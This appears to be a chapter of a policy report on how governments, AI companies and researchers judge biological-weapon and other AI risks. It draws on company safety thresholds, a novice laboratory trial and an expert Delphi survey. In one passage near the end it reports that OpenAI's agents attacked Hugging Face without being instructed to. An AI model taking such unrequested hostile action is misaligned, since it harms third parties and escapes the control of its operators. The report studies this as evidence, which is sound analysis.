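
In June 2025, according to Dataconomy, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that some successors to its o3 model would probably reach the High level in biology. The following month the company applied that level to ChatGPT agent, although it lacked definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra focuses on cyber attack and the model's own behaviour, and omits biological weapons.

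According to the same summary, Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the top level, for cyber attack. Under the 2025 framework, the company would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections and then released it. A Critical rating therefore still allows release, under conditions that OpenAI sets and judges for itself.

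The most detailed recent findings come from Anthropic (2026). The company says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any of its models passes CB-1, a threshold for chemical and biological weapons risk. It treats them as if they do, and uses automated filters to block requests for help with such weapons. With these measures, it considers the risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons "low but not negligible".

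In October 2026 Anthropic applied CB-1 to Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for high-volume work. If Anthropic's judgements are right, cheap models had gained an ability that companies associated with their best models in 2025 within about eighteen months. Safeguards on a company's own service cannot protect against an open-weight model with similar abilities, because users can remove that model's safeguards. Callahan said such models were not the focus of her report.

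Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5, its leading model of September 2026, did not reach CB-2. Experts who tried it on difficult work found that it struggled to produce new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on summaries of papers, and it made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. These faults are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist, but developers are working hard to fix them.

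Anthropic had been less sure about an earlier model, Mythos 5. In its *Claude Fable 5* documentation of June 2026, the company concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

A recent change of wording helps explain how both statements could be true. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, says the threshold used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The version described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. But under the earlier wording, as ConductAtlas summarises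 it, it would be hard to conclude that a model giving significant help to well-resourced groups fell below the threshold. The new wording may describe the worst danger better, but outsiders have a reason to ask for independent judgement when a company rewords a threshold shortly before a close decision.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent paper, examines the public evidence for Anthropic's finding on a later model and notes that the finding depends on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests are probably the best available, since an automated quiz cannot show whether a model improves an expert's judgement, but they are slow and expensive to repeat. Anthropic used only automated tests of Haiku 5.5's biological abilities because the model was not among its most advanced.

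### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. Neither the officials nor the companies had published one. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions and received no technical instruction.

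The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The internet group, which was the control, had roughly the tools of 2021, so this comparison is close to the one in OpenAI's definition of High. It gives no sign that the models of mid-2025 met that definition.

The result is also much less certain than the two percentages suggest. With so few successes, the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of its level without AI or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so the trial cannot rule out such an effect.

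Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish. After seeing that completion rates were low, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combined the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but a very large average effect is unlikely for those models and users.

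The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a physical technique that is hard to describe in words. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most technical planning, and a beginner is unlikely to notice such mistakes. Janjeva and colleagues had similarly argued in 2023 that there was "a significant technical leap" between questioning a chatbot and making a lethal material.

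Applying this result to the models of late 2026 would be wrong because newer models make different mistakes, users have had more practice, and developers can connect a model to specialised tools or laboratory equipment. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The researchers cautioned against using their findings to estimate the worst case. Nobody had published a comparable trial with 2026 models by the end of that year.

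Other limitations could mean that the trial overstated the danger. The researchers spared participants several difficulties that an attacker would face: they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. Someone who completed every task would still have been far from making a weapon. The models also ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

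Written tests have shown larger effects. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that people without expertise were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone. Both findings could easily be right, because AI can improve a written plan much more than it can improve a person's practical skill in carrying it out.

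### Why the answers differ

The same differences appear when these groups discuss cyber attack or loss of control.

| | Governments | Companies | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they assess | An attacker, a target or an emergency | A model about to be released | A measurable effect in a particular setting |
| Main evidence | Intelligence, expert judgement, past cases | Tests on their own models, records of use | Experiments, surveys, published data |
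| What they withhold | Sources, methods and some conclusions | Details of tests, users and safeguards | Usually little, except where publication could help an attacker |
| Pressure on their judgement | Blame for a disaster that nobody foresaw | Sales, competition, reputation, the threat of regulation | Funding and the appeal of a striking result |
| Period covered | Usually one to five years | Mainly until the next important model | The period of the study |
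| Error they most want to avoid | Failing to prevent an attack | Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, or restricting a safe one | Claiming an effect that is not there |

The last row explains much of the apparent conflict over biology. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon. A month later, Hong and colleagues began a trial that gave novices the same family of models, and they found no significant effect. This does not show that Anthropic was wrong, because failing to demonstrate an effect is different from ruling one out, and when evidence is scarce, it is often impossible to do either.

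This also means that ministers should not be reassured by "no significant difference" or alarmed by "we cannot rule it out" without more information. Policymakers would do better to ask how large the effect could be, given all the evidence, and what it would cost to prepare for it. Companies' public summaries rarely include such estimates. The trial does include one, but only for older models and ordinary beginners.

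Governments and companies have good reasons to keep some biological findings private, because a detailed account of where a model helped most could guide an attacker. The trial's researchers asked an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to approve publication. But secrecy can hide weak evidence as well as dangerous knowledge, and outsiders usually cannot tell which it is hiding. Publishing the number of people tested, the comparison group and the size of the effect would usually be safe, even when the tasks must stay secret.

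Researchers' open, careful work takes time. The trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared only in February 2026, after companies had released better models. Company tests are more current but less independent.

### Shared evidence

The three groups also depend on one another. AISI tests companies' models, usually with access the companies grant voluntarily, and companies cite outside testing to support their own conclusions. Anthropic reports results from a test that the security company Gray Swan built with AISI and its American counterpart to measure resistance to hidden instructions. Companies also give governments evidence that only companies can collect, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign.

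OpenAI uses the American government's list of the most dangerous biological agents as the standard for its Critical level. For nuclear and radiological weapons, the company says it would consult government specialists, because much of the information is classified. A company's chemists and biologists can assess many answers in their own fields, but they cannot lawfully check an answer against a secret weapon design.

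Even the academic trial was partly funded by industry, through the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. These precautions make it much harder for a funder to influence the findings, but a funder could still influence which questions researchers study.

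The International AI Safety Report is the best-known attempt to combine the evidence. The British government commissioned it from scientists after the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the first full edition as the work of 100 experts, with an advisory panel of representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. The report summarises research without recommending particular policies.

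The independence of the *International AI Safety Report (2025)* series depends on the scientists' control of the text, because the organisation behind it is partly governmental. The second update to the 2025 edition names staff at AISI and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, as its secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. AISI produces some of the evidence and also helps run the project that reviews it. The wide membership offers some protection, since Chinese scientists, American academics and European officials are unlikely to share AISI's interests.

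According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the report's February 2026 edition found growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber attacks. The scientists reported that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that AI would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is better evidence of how companies responded to uncertainty than of AI providing such help. When a government cites the international report and a company then cites that government, the same few tests can start to look like a broad consensus.

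### How 272 experts rank the risks

Researchers who want to rank dangers as different as a possible epidemic and mass unemployment have to rely on judgement, because experiments cannot compare them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming that organisations took no new measures against AI risks before late 2030.

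These are the five risks that the experts considered most severe, with the nearest official treatment:

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Official treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | AISI tests for them; no entry in the British register |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | A feature of one British scenario for 2030; American policy aims to win the race |
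| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Prominent in British and American documents |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | Britain's *Chronic Risks Analysis* mentions the market power of large companies |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Officials mostly warn of deliberate disinformation |

The order of this list means very little, because the first and fifth scores differ by only 0.05 points. Experts and governments agree about weapons and cyber attack. They differ most over competition, which the experts see as a danger in itself because it rewards releasing unsafe systems hastily. Governments can hardly assess that danger impartially, because they are competing themselves. The fifth risk mainly concerns errors that AI systems spread by accident, which official warnings about foreign propaganda tend to leave out.

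A 21% chance within five years would fall in the same band as the British register's pandemic scenario. But Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. A series of cyber attacks could therefore qualify through financial losses alone, without killing anybody. The category also combines malicious software with autonomous, biological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't give a separate probability of biological attack.

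Other facts also support treating the figures as a measure of concern. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who choose to answer a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Forecasters with good track records have given much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though they were judging a far worse catastrophe.

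The trial of novices gives a small reason for caution about expert forecasts. Specialists and successful forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the main tasks. They overestimated both rates and expected a clear benefit from AI that did not appear.

Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone surveyed to name the three risks that worried them most. The experts disagreed widely. They chose weapons and cyber attacks most often, but only 26.8% did so, while 23.5% chose concentration of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. A government that quotes "the experts" in support of its own list is therefore probably quoting a minority.

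When the experts assumed sensible and affordable countermeasures, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyber attacks fell to 12%. Four other risks, most of which security agencies can do little about, also stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

### The case against a security framing

Many scholars, including some security researchers, think that governments overlook other harms when they treat AI mainly as a security problem. Janjeva and colleagues wrote that discussions of national security and technology had historically focused on adversaries, and called for more attention to unintended harm. Their main example was "improper AI adoption", in which a hospital, public service or electricity company rushes to use an unsuitable system for fear of missing out.

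In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker object instead that the focus on hypothetical CBRN weapons has drawn attention away from how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets. The official documents give this some support, since British officials excluded all military uses from their 2023 assessment of generative AI. Officials looking for hostile actors will naturally pay less attention to what their own government does.

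Critics also fear that security agencies will make decisions about AI in secret and that the people affected will be unable to challenge them. Secrecy can do practical as well as democratic harm. Anthropic's broader biology safeguards for Opus 5.5 limit access to research abilities that people could use "for harm as well as good". A scientist working on a vaccine may lose useful help because of a test whose details outsiders cannot see. The restriction may still be justified, but scientists need a way to appeal against it.

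Other critics think a focus on national security draws attention away from bias, work and civil rights. A biased benefits system, for example, harms people with little political influence and does not look like an attack on the state. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected for a similar reason when AISI dropped bias from its remit.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people changed their workplaces, laws and habits. They argue that new methods can appear quickly, but useful and reliable products take longer, and adoption takes longer still, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This delay would give society time to adapt.

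On this view, governments should try to make society resilient and be wary of restricting AI to a few trusted companies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often cannot detect a malicious request, because the harmful purpose does not appear in the conversation. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, for example in email filters and secure software. They also think gradual harms, such as discrimination, worse working conditions, inequality and mass surveillance, deserve more attention than catastrophes that depend on speculative assumptions.

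The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Installing updates promptly was a good defence against most ARTEX attacks, whichever model the attackers chose. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which is hard to describe as the ordinary misuse of a tool. One such case does not refute the essay, which predicted accidents, but it makes control look less straightforward than the essay suggested.

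Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI quickly, including professionals who did not wait for their employers' approval, and that AI might speed up its own development. They also thought it reckless to wait for overwhelming evidence of a danger before preparing for it. This last point does not depend on their forecasts, because preparing for an unlikely disaster can make sense if the preparation is cheap enough, as governments accept when they plan for pandemics.

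Defenders of the security approach can also question whether it crowds out other concerns. In three experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is evidence about public attention. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a department cannot use the same staff and money on two problems at once.

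Governments can, however, divide the work among departments. In *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks*, Turner reports that Yvette Cooper, as Foreign Secretary, planned to call AI the biggest security challenge of the decade. She was due to warn of attempts to destabilise democracies, automated cyber attacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, all of which involve a hostile actor. Meanwhile, other officials were asking for evidence on the safety of toys that contain AI. This division is reasonable if the other departments have comparable powers and budgets. Critics worry that they often do not, and a consultation does not show whether they do.

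The argument for resilience is most useful for biological weapons, but also most limited. Disease surveillance, vaccine research and checks on suppliers would protect people from natural epidemics as well as attacks, and the homeland security office recommended some similar measures. But society usually learns to manage a new technology by making mistakes and correcting them, and a contagious disease could kill a great many people before anyone had learned enough to respond. Some restrictions on the models themselves are therefore reasonable, even though the evidence that AI makes such weapons easier to develop is still weak. The same reasoning gives much less support to secrecy about fraud, bias or job losses, because publishing the evidence would rarely help an attacker.
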